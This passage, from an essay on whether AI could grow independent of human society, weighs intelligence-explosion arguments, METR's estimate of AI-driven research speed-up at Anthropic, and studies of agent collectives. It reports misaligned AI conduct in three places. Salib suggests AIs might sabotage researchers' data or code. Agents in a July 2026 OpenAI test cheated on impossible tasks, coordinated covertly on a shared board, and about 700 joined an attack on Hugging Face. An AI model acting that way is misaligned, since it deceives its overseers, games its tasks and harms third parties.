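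Benthall thinks an AI would also run out of ways to improve its predictions by changing itself. It can make its calculations more accurate until they are exact, and faster until they reach the limit of its hardware. It can't improve the assumptions it starts from except by luck or by learning from data. Any further improvement would need better hardware or better data, and both depend on the AI's surroundings. This is a good reason to think that a completely isolated AI would eventually stop improving, but we can't tell from it when that would happen, because present systems may be very far below these limits.

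### Do ideas get harder faster than researchers multiply?

Thorstad accepts that an intelligence explosion is physically possible. Apart from his demand for extraordinary evidence, he has four objections to the growth it would require. One is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where people catch the easiest fish first. In the United States, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad agrees that AIs could hold more knowledge than human researchers, but he argues that good ideas would get harder for them to find too.

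Progress can still accelerate as ideas get harder to find, though, if research effort grows faster than the difficulty does, as a commenter points out on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives reasons to expect this. It measures AI research effort by the number of human researchers needed to match it. It estimates that better training and algorithms were improving AI by a factor of 10 a year, while the computing power for running it was growing by a factor of 2.5. Together, these would allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold each year. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, so AI research effort was growing some 600 times as fast.

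They then apply a standard economic model of research:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left-hand side is the growth rate of technology, A, and S is research effort. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, so 100 times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast. They set β at 2.4 for the economy as a whole. With these values, a century of progress in a decade would take roughly a 600-fold increase in research effort. In their conservative scenario, once AI has matched human researchers, effort grows fivefold each year. Over ten years, that is a ten-millionfold increase, enough for more than three centuries of progress.

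The number of AI researchers is a strong reply to the fishing argument, but it depends on the form of the equation relating progress to research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a footnote that much research may have to wait for experiments that can only be run one after another. If progress therefore rises only with the logarithm of effort, a ten-millionfold increase in effort gives technological growth of about 20% a year. That is more than the roughly 15% a year needed to fit a century of progress into a decade, but it doesn't yet allow for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that the case is then no longer clear.

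Part of the growth in AI research effort also comes from companies buying more chips every year. An AI outside society would lose that part, so its independence depends more on whether better software alone could keep the process going. If research effort rises in proportion to A, growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. For the whole economy, λ is 0.75 and β is 2.4, so this condition is far from met. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that software is different, because estimates from several areas suggest that doubling research effort more than doubles performance. They still put the chance of an accelerating software loop at only about even. Many useful inventions fail this test. The photocopier, for example, helped engineers design the next photocopier, but not enough to make progress accelerate.

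### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad also argues that the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. If engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of an algorithm's work, the algorithm can run at most ten times as fast, however much they speed up that part. Better hardware requires mines, power stations and factories, and he doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight.

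MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if drug trials took as long as ever. They argue that AIs could get more from old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and plan the rest with the equivalent of millions of years of human thought. To allow for the remaining delays, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that making a century's progress in a decade would take a ten-thousandfold increase in research effort, rather than about a thousandfold.

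The extra factor of ten may be less generous than it looks, because the model they use to check it sets σ to 1, which means more thinking can always make up for missing equipment. Thorstad doubts this assumption. An average across fields also doesn't show whether an AI could get a particular thing it needs. For example, an AI that had transformed mathematics would still have to replace its chips when they wore out.

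Thorstad's third objection is that growth eventually runs into the laws of physics. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips already risk overheating, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. He is surely right that growth must stop somewhere, but a limit far above human ability would stop an intelligence explosion only after it had produced a superintelligence. Chalmers sees little reason to think that human intelligence is close to any physical limit, since it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach one. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate very roughly that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does. If so, there is still a lot of room for better software on existing chips.

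### Weak returns to hardware

The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about a 33-million-fold increase. Thorstad doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, where exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence responds to computing power as weakly as this, exponential growth in intelligence would need computing power to grow even faster than exponentially.

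Some of these gains look small because of the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are designed so that an extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to suggest a better measure, and the forum commenter suggests the amount of research that AI can do for a given cost. If the cost falls fast enough, AIs could do vastly more intellectual work than people, whether or not each AI is vastly more intelligent. This measure is also more useful here, because an AI becomes independent when it can do the work that society now does for it.

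Thorstad argues that rapid growth would have to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted it would become infinite by 2026. It is now a little over 8 billion. Another commenter asked why a few days of explosive growth wouldn't be enough. Thorstad replied that a brief acceleration would produce something like population growth since 1800, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. Lasting growth may be necessary for the singularity as he defines it, in which machines exceed our intelligence by as much as we exceed that of mice. But an AI might need to improve much less to become independent. It would have to become good enough to run its own supply chain, and could then stop improving.

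### Would an AI build its own successor?

An AI that could improve itself might decide not to. Chalmers thought motives were more likely than technical obstacles to prevent an intelligence explosion, because machines might be intelligent enough to see that creating successors was not in their interest. The law professor Peter Salib develops this idea in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). People worry that a more capable AI would have goals that conflict with theirs and the power to pursue them. Salib argues that an AI considering whether to build a more capable AI would have the same reason to worry.

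Giving the successor the same goal might not help, because an AI can learn a different goal from the one its training rewards. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so the AI learned to collect every key. It still collected them all when researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests. Salib also imagines a paperclip-making AI that has come to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value that instead. The two now compete for metal, and the successor is more capable. An AI that retrained itself would risk changing its own goals in a similar way.

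What an AI would do depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the danger of doing so, and aligning a successor (making sure it shares the AI's goals).

| Order in which the abilities appear | What Salib expects the AI to do |
|---|---|
| Improve, see the danger, align | Improve for a while, then stop until it can align a successor |
| Improve, align, see the danger | Improve without a pause |
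| See the danger, improve, align | Wait until it can align a successor |
| See the danger, align, improve | Wait until it can do both |
| Align, see the danger, improve | Improve as soon as it can |
| Align, improve, see the danger | Improve as soon as it can |

Salib thinks that seeing the danger of AI is easier than advancing it, and that alignment is the hardest. Most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicted that once AI reached roughly human level, progress would level off for a time, "at least if AIs have their way".

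Companies, rather than AIs, mostly decide when to train the next model, and progress has not levelled off even though AI now outperforms most people at many kinds of intellectual work. Salib foresaw that people might keep improving AI by themselves, or with narrow tools that are unaware of their own goals. He suggests that AIs might resist by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code. But an AI that expects its developers to replace it anyway has a reason to help, since it might then influence what the replacement values.

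Competition could also overcome an AI's reluctance, as it seems to have overcome many people's. But Salib thinks AIs might cooperate better than we do, for example by showing one another their code, and that at first there would be few of them to persuade. Chalmers thinks a single AI+ that greatly valued creating successors may be enough for an explosion if it is the first AI+, but that otherwise the others might be able to stop it.

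An AI could grow without building a successor with a new mind. It could make exact copies of itself, which have the same goals as the original. Salib replies that the goal might be to maximise the metal that *this* machine bends, which would make each copy a rival, and that large groups often act in ways none of their members intended. He accepts that faster hardware would be a relatively safe improvement, although people would probably notice an AI building a semiconductor factory. These exceptions matter for independence because millions of copies on faster chips might be able to take over a supply chain even if no AI ever risked redesigning itself. Salib's argument gives an AI that did want to redesign itself a reason to wait only until it had solved alignment.

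### Why speed doesn't settle the matter

Suppose none of these obstacles stopped an AI from becoming a thousand times better at research within a year. It would still depend on people for electricity and new chips. The AI might have an excellent design for an automated chip factory, but somebody would have to build the first one. Rapid self-improvement would probably make independence easier, but it would not be enough by itself.

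MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how dependence on human labour might end through a process they call an industrial explosion. Robots would mine materials, build factories and power plants, and make more robots and chips. People would have to help build the first general-purpose robots, so the process would start gradually. In one of their calculations, a $100,000 robot does a job that pays a person $50,000 a year. The robot works about five times as many hours, so it brings in $250,000 a year. Even after running costs, it pays for itself within six months, and the owner can buy another. The number of robots could then double every few months.

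Resources would not run out soon. They estimate that solar panels on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts could supply 100 times as much energy as people now use, though the panels might need about 20 billion tons of copper. That is roughly three times the copper that geologists have found or expect to find in deposits like those mined today, and much of it would therefore have to come from poorer rock.

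The robot calculation assumes that employers pay for the work and owners reinvest the profits. If AIs stopped needing human workers this way, they would have done so through a market, which is an institution. Their intelligence alone doesn't settle whether they would still need the market afterwards.

AIs could also become independent slowly. Suppose that keeping a population of AIs running takes 100 kinds of work, that people do all of them today, and that machines learn to do two more each year. After 50 years the AIs would need no human labour, even though there was never a sudden jump in intelligence. If every kind of work is essential, they would depend on people until machines could do the last one. Even after 49 years, with machines doing 98 of the 100, the remaining workers could still stop everything by going on strike.

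## What does the record so far show about AI improving AI?

AI has begun to take over AI research. At the companies that build the leading models, AI now writes the code for many experiments and monitors them, and the companies use the results to build the next model. In November 2026 an outside group published a detailed estimate of how much this speeds up progress.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

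METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, studied Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal records of test scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used for training. They saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that they did not ask to try those models and were not given the chance.

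Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as a good result. The team would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or near 3 times.

The estimate may well be right, but readers can't check much of the evidence behind it. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's team had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR could list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, such as estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models, but not their content. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides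 computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and METR admits that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

### Where the figure comes from

The main public evidence is AECI, a score that combines results from many tests into one number. It is Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. The speed of progress is the slope of a line fitted to models' scores, plotted against the dates the models became available. For models that Anthropic kept to itself, METR could use the date when most employees got access.

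As the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports, scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. The multiplier is the ratio of the two slopes:

$$\frac{29\ \text{points a year}}{15\ \text{points a year}} \approx 1.9$$

At the new rate, models therefore improve nearly as much in one year as they did in two at the old rate, though this doesn't mean they become twice as good at anything.

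METR gives this figure a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of scale matters at least as much, which makes Chalmers's worry about units of intelligence a practical one. Nobody can measure a test's difficulty the way they measure length, so the size of a point depends on an assumption about how difficulty varies among tasks. If the step up from the older tests to the newest ones is only half as large as the index assumes, a model that has just passed the newest tests has gained about 15 points instead of 29, and the acceleration disappears. METR tried several such assumptions and got figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

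There are also few models to plot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos had jumped ahead and the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

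The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suggests another explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025. The rate for the industry's best models did not quadruple, so Anthropic's doubling may have come from the same improvement a year late. This fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. If the same improvement explains most of Anthropic's speedup, its graph mainly shows the effect of a discovery that a company can make only once.

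Even if the doubling is real and AI caused it, two straight lines with a bend between them show only that the pace rose once, while an intelligence explosion requires the pace to keep rising.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that the cause is not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, but much of its evidence for crediting AI is redacted. If the pace has risen to 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives the same figure from METR's estimates. Without AI's contribution, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace.

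One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and pointed to research showing that people answer such questions inaccurately.

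Controlled experiments are more reliable. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to speed up a model-training program. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task, and success could be measured by timing the program. But it is direct evidence that a newer model can help people more than an older one did with a piece of AI research, which must happen repeatedly for recursive self-improvement.

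METR's 80% also depends on who gets credit for extra chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, distinguishes the computing power that trains a new model from the computing power that runs researchers' experiments. He uses a model in which software progress depends on research labour, L, and computing power for experiments, C:

$$\text{progress} \propto L^{0.55}\, C^{0.45}$$

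If AI makes researchers several times as productive, the company has a strong reason to give them more computing power too, since ideas are of little use until they are tested. If labour and computing power rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect, and AI's share of the whole acceleration falls from 80% to 44%. If extra chips are expensive or hard to get, the company will add fewer of them, and AI's share will be larger. Figures for Anthropic's research inputs would help determine that share, but according to 凤凰网, the public version omits them.

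The split matters for independence, since an AI outside society could not buy more chips.

### Longer tasks and weaker judgement

METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

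Models did much worse when METR asked for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by reinforcement learning when a computer can check the answer, but this is harder when success is vague or takes months to appear, as in choosing a new research direction. In the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, too, it was mainly Alpöge who chose the approach.

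These results don't show that judgement is beyond machines, and Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. But the fastest measured progress so far is in the parts of research that are easiest to check, and METR's estimate for Anthropic mainly covers those parts.

### Anthropic's threshold and Kaplan's account

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives two conditions for meeting it. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI's work, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs, must be a plausible cause.

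Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling of the pace. A private version was more tentative. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

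On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its public share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because expecting the acceleration is enough to meet the threshold. A company has legal reasons to be careful about what it tells investors, so the statement is some evidence of what Anthropic believes. It adds little to METR's measurements as evidence that AI has already doubled the pace.

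Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms, more than computing power, have driven recent growth in what models can do. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most advanced of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders have usually overestimated the number. Yet Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

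Both can be true, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. An AI with a fixed stock of chips could still look for better algorithms, so Kaplan's account makes independence in growth somewhat easier to imagine. But the AI could run only as many experiments as those chips allowed, and only until they wore out.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

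Cotra first separates the progress due to better algorithms from the progress due to more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles from two units to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms had originally contributed two units, doubling the total from three to six would require five from algorithms, so they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

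The second step separates researchers' labour from computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and only labour increases, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour. Doubling progress therefore takes four times as much labour.

Third, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about ten, which is like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day. This is close to the 12 in the staff polls.

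In the last step, the process compounds as better models speed up researchers further and the researchers build better models sooner. This would lead to superintelligence within a year under what Cotra calls a naive extrapolation.

The estimate of ten is sensitive to its assumptions. If Kaplan is right that algorithms provide most of the progress, work on them needs to have sped up only a little more than twofold, and the second step gives a figure closer to four than nine. If Tadepalli is right that experiments have received more computing power, the figure falls further. Doubling that power, beyond its usual growth, would reduce nine to four and a half. A smaller speedup of researchers so far would leave less to compound. The estimate's agreement with the staff polls is weak support because METR has little trust in those polls.

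The extrapolation has very few data points. In one model, Lifland and colleagues suppose that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.2 times its old level in May 2026 and to 1.7 times in November. If the pace keeps multiplying by the same factor every six months, it will be about 3.4 times the old level in November 2027. But if the excess over the old pace, which grew from 0.2 to 0.7, is what keeps multiplying by the same factor, the pace will be almost ten times the old level by then. Both curves fit the two points exactly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, similarly warns about forecasting exponential growth from noisy observations. He thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility but worries that some people now treat it as the baseline.

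Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, with central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 depending on the method. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was under 4% in even their most aggressive forecast. They were right to update on new evidence, but a forecast that moved this far because of one report could also move back.

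Tom Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) thinks there is strong new evidence that AI will soon do all of AI research, and moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. Continued acceleration requires more capable models to supply more research labour, that labour to increase the total research effort, and that effort to produce still more capable models.

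Davidson now thinks the first of these links is much stronger than he had supposed, but he is less sure about the second. In his view, progress doubled although computing power grew no faster than before, which counts against economists who expected a shortage of chips to cancel out any extra labour. This inference fails if Tadepalli is right about the chips for experiments. Even if Davidson is right, a shortage of computing power could hold research back later. Some algorithms may also become useful only in training runs larger than any yet attempted. He concludes that an explosion may or may not happen, though he expects full automation to make progress two or three times as fast even without one.

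*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. The finding also concerns a company that can buy more chips when it needs them, so an AI without suppliers might face a bottleneck that Anthropic does not.

### From an idea to the next model

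Following one improvement helps show where research still depends on people. Suppose a researcher suspects a model would learn faster if its training problems came in a different order.

| Step | What AI can do now | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Suggest other orders to try | Researchers' judgement about which ideas deserve time |
| Code | Write the code for each test | A researcher's account of what to test |
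| Experiment | Start the runs and watch for faults | Chips, electricity, and a company decision about who may use them |
| Evaluation | Run tests and take extra measurements | People who design good tests and decide what the results mean |
| Training run | Help the staff who plan and run it | A great many chips, the capital to pay for them, and a decision to go ahead |
| Release | Start work inside the company | A company decision about who may use the model, and money from customers and investors for the next round |

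AI saves the most time at the second step. A researcher who used to spend a day or two coding one test can now hand ten versions of the idea to AI agents and see which works best. But ten tests use about ten times as many chips as one. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written article, quotes a researcher interviewed by METR who said that the work was now limited only by ideas and computing power, no longer by code. As AI reduces the labour needed, the researcher's choice of ideas and the company's supply of chips matter more.

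If the new order works, the company has to decide whether to use it in the next large training run. A method that helps a small model may not help a large one, and a failed run wastes weeks on expensive machines. The company also has to choose between this improvement and others, and between training a new model and serving the customers of the old one. AI could advise on these decisions, but managers currently have the authority to make them.

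A model does not have to be released publicly to help build its successor. Anthropic's employees use models that the public has never seen, so this work can begin before anyone outside the company knows the model exists. But the company still has to pay for the next round of development. It can sell access to its models or raise money from investors, both of which depend on customers, contracts and financial markets.

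### Faster researchers and absent ones

AI that assists research makes people faster, but if AI ran the research cycle by itself, improvement would continue after the people left. To tell the two apart, we can ask what would happen if either the AI or the researchers stopped working. On METR's figures, Anthropic without AI would return to about 1.2 times its old pace, at least once its staff got used to writing code again. Without its researchers, progress would probably become very slow. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training with full autonomy, although staff described "signs of life" that suggest it may do so soon.

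The 80% estimate means that AI caused most of the increase in speed, not that AI does 80% of the research or that the company needs only a fifth of its staff. AI could account for most of the increase even if the research still depends on people.

The record so far supports a weak form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps people build better AI and the better AI helps them more. It doesn't yet include a case where AI carried a leading model through the whole cycle without human help. That could change quickly if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027. But a superhuman AI researcher, as they define it, would replace only the research staff, and the company would still need chips, electricity and capital.

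Lifland and colleagues also estimate a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Such AI could negotiate with the power company, order chips and manage the accounts, so the cycle might need no office staff. It would still need workers in chip factories and power stations, and some way of getting them to work.

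## Would AI systems form a society of their own?

If AIs took over all the office work at an AI company, thousands of them would have to divide up tasks, keep one another informed and settle who decides what. People do this through institutions, and Evans and colleagues expect AIs to need them too. They think intelligence will grow "like a city" rather than as a single mind.

They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence were social, that today's models reason well because they simulate a debate, and that the next leap will come from people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents. The last claim is a forecast, and it could turn out wrong even if the other two are true.

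Evans and colleagues say that none of the leaps they describe was an upgrade to individual brains. The earliest was among primates, whose intelligence they say rose with group size and not with the difficulty of the habitat. But the social brain hypothesis, which they cite for this, holds that life in bigger groups favoured the evolution of better brains, so this leap was partly an upgrade to individual brains. Writing and law fit their claim better, since human brains can hardly have changed much in the few thousand years since people invented them.

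Past leaps may also have been social for a reason that doesn't apply to machines. Brains evolve very slowly, so once people had roughly their present brains, only their organisation could change quickly. Engineers can redesign an AI in months. We therefore can't infer from history whether AI will gain more from better organisation or from better individual models. Evans and colleagues partly allow for this by making the forecast conditional on AI following the path of earlier transitions.

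### Arguments inside a single model

The evidence about today's models comes mainly from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote. The researchers gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models built from the same foundations. They then used another AI to count signs of conversation in the models' reasoning, such as questions followed by answers and changes of viewpoint. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of viewpoint, even after allowing for its greater length. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included an objection that the molecule was a different one, while the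 ordinary model went straight on to a wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the conversational style helps by altering a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 while it solved number puzzles. One puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and a solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They identified a pattern of activity in the model that accompanies expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". When they strengthened this pattern, accuracy on 1,024 puzzles rose from 27.1% to 54.8%.

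They also trained a small model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58%, and it began to question and contradict itself more often. In another experiment, some models were first trained on solutions written as conversations, and others on solutions to the same problems written as monologues. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, one model got about 38% of puzzles right if it had been trained on conversations and 28% if it had been trained on monologues. For a different model, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and 18%.

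So a habit of arguing with themselves seems to help these models learn to solve problems. Evans and colleagues go further and say conversation causes reasoning models' advantage on hard tasks. The experiments that changed a model's behaviour used small models and fairly simple tasks, and one result counts against this claim. When Kim and colleagues suppressed the surprise pattern, the reasoning became less conversational, but accuracy fell only from 27.1% to 23.8%. Strengthening the pattern also made the model check its results about six more times per puzzle. In the researchers' statistical analysis, checking and similar habits explain roughly a fifth of the gain. The rest could be due to the exchange of viewpoints or to something they didn't measure.

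It is also unclear whether a mind with no experience of society would reason this way. The models had been trained on a vast number of human conversations before reinforcement learning began, so reinforcement learning may have strengthened a habit they had already learned from people. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the models simulate a group or one mind imagining a group.

### Agreeing on a letter

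Separate agents can also form conventions that nobody gave them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 agents played a naming game. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent could see only its own last five turns, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group. All the agents in a group ran on the same language model. With three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter within about 15 rounds, and with the fourth it took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

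The groups developed preferences that their members lacked at the start. When the only choices were Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 at first picked each about equally often. But an agent that had failed to match with M and then with Q chose M on its next turn 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45% of the time. These differences added up as agents met, and groups tended to settle on M, which testing each agent only on its first move would not have predicted.

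Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the other letter, to see how many it would take to overturn a settled convention. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. A similar experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25%.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the models may only have been reproducing what their training data contained about such games. They described the game to 14 models and asked what it was. Most identified it as a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

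The original team replied in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). When they asked models how many opponents there were, the models always answered "one". If agents had followed the advice for two players and stuck to their first success, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. If the models had been reproducing an outcome they already knew, a small minority would not have overturned it.

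The reply is convincing about how the group reached agreement, since the rule that a group should choose M isn't in any textbook. But Barrie and Törnberg may still be right that the models learned how to coordinate from human writing, and then used that ability to form a new convention. A shared letter is also far simpler than an institution. Everyone in the game gains by conforming, whereas a market or a court has to keep working when some people would gain by cheating.

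### Two million agents and very few replies

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has over two million members, and Evans and colleagues see it as an early glimpse of the future they predict. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether Moltbook's members are more capable together than alone. They created agents that passed for ordinary members and had them post tasks with known answers.

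The hardest tasks posted on Moltbook were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. More than 98% of them received no comments. With unanswered questions counted as wrong, Moltbook scored under 0.2%, while two leading models of the time, working alone, scored 7.0% and 15.7%. This comparison mostly measures how rarely agents reply. The 35 questions that received comments are more informative. At least one comment was correct on four of them, and the discussion as a whole reached the right answer on three. The two models got five and seven of the same questions right. Discussion didn't improve the answers, though the differences are too small to show that it made them worse.

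Easier tasks helped to explain the failure. In 103 posts, Li and colleagues set school arithmetic problems and scattered the necessary facts among several comments. Agents outside the research team ignored 93 of the posts. They made 12 attempts on the other ten, and 11 were correct. Another 50 posts asked agents only to continue a count, for example by adding two to the last number. Thirty-five of these got no reply. The other 15 drew 17 comments, six of which gave the right next number.

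Li and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked interaction more than ability. This seems right, since members of Moltbook had no common task and no duty to answer each other. The result is evidence against the idea that a large enough number of agents will automatically become a collective intelligence, but it provides little evidence about agents that have a reason to cooperate.

Organised agents have done much better. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents had written in 11 days under one researcher. They had a shared goal and could use a proof checker to check whether each piece was correct. But a person was in charge, so the project doesn't show that AIs can organise themselves. To learn how much the organisation contributed, someone would also have to give a single agent the same computing power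 and see how far it got.

### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI unintentionally tested whether AI agents would organise themselves. It launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and intended each to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work at the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board between 8 and 13 July. Many of these agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

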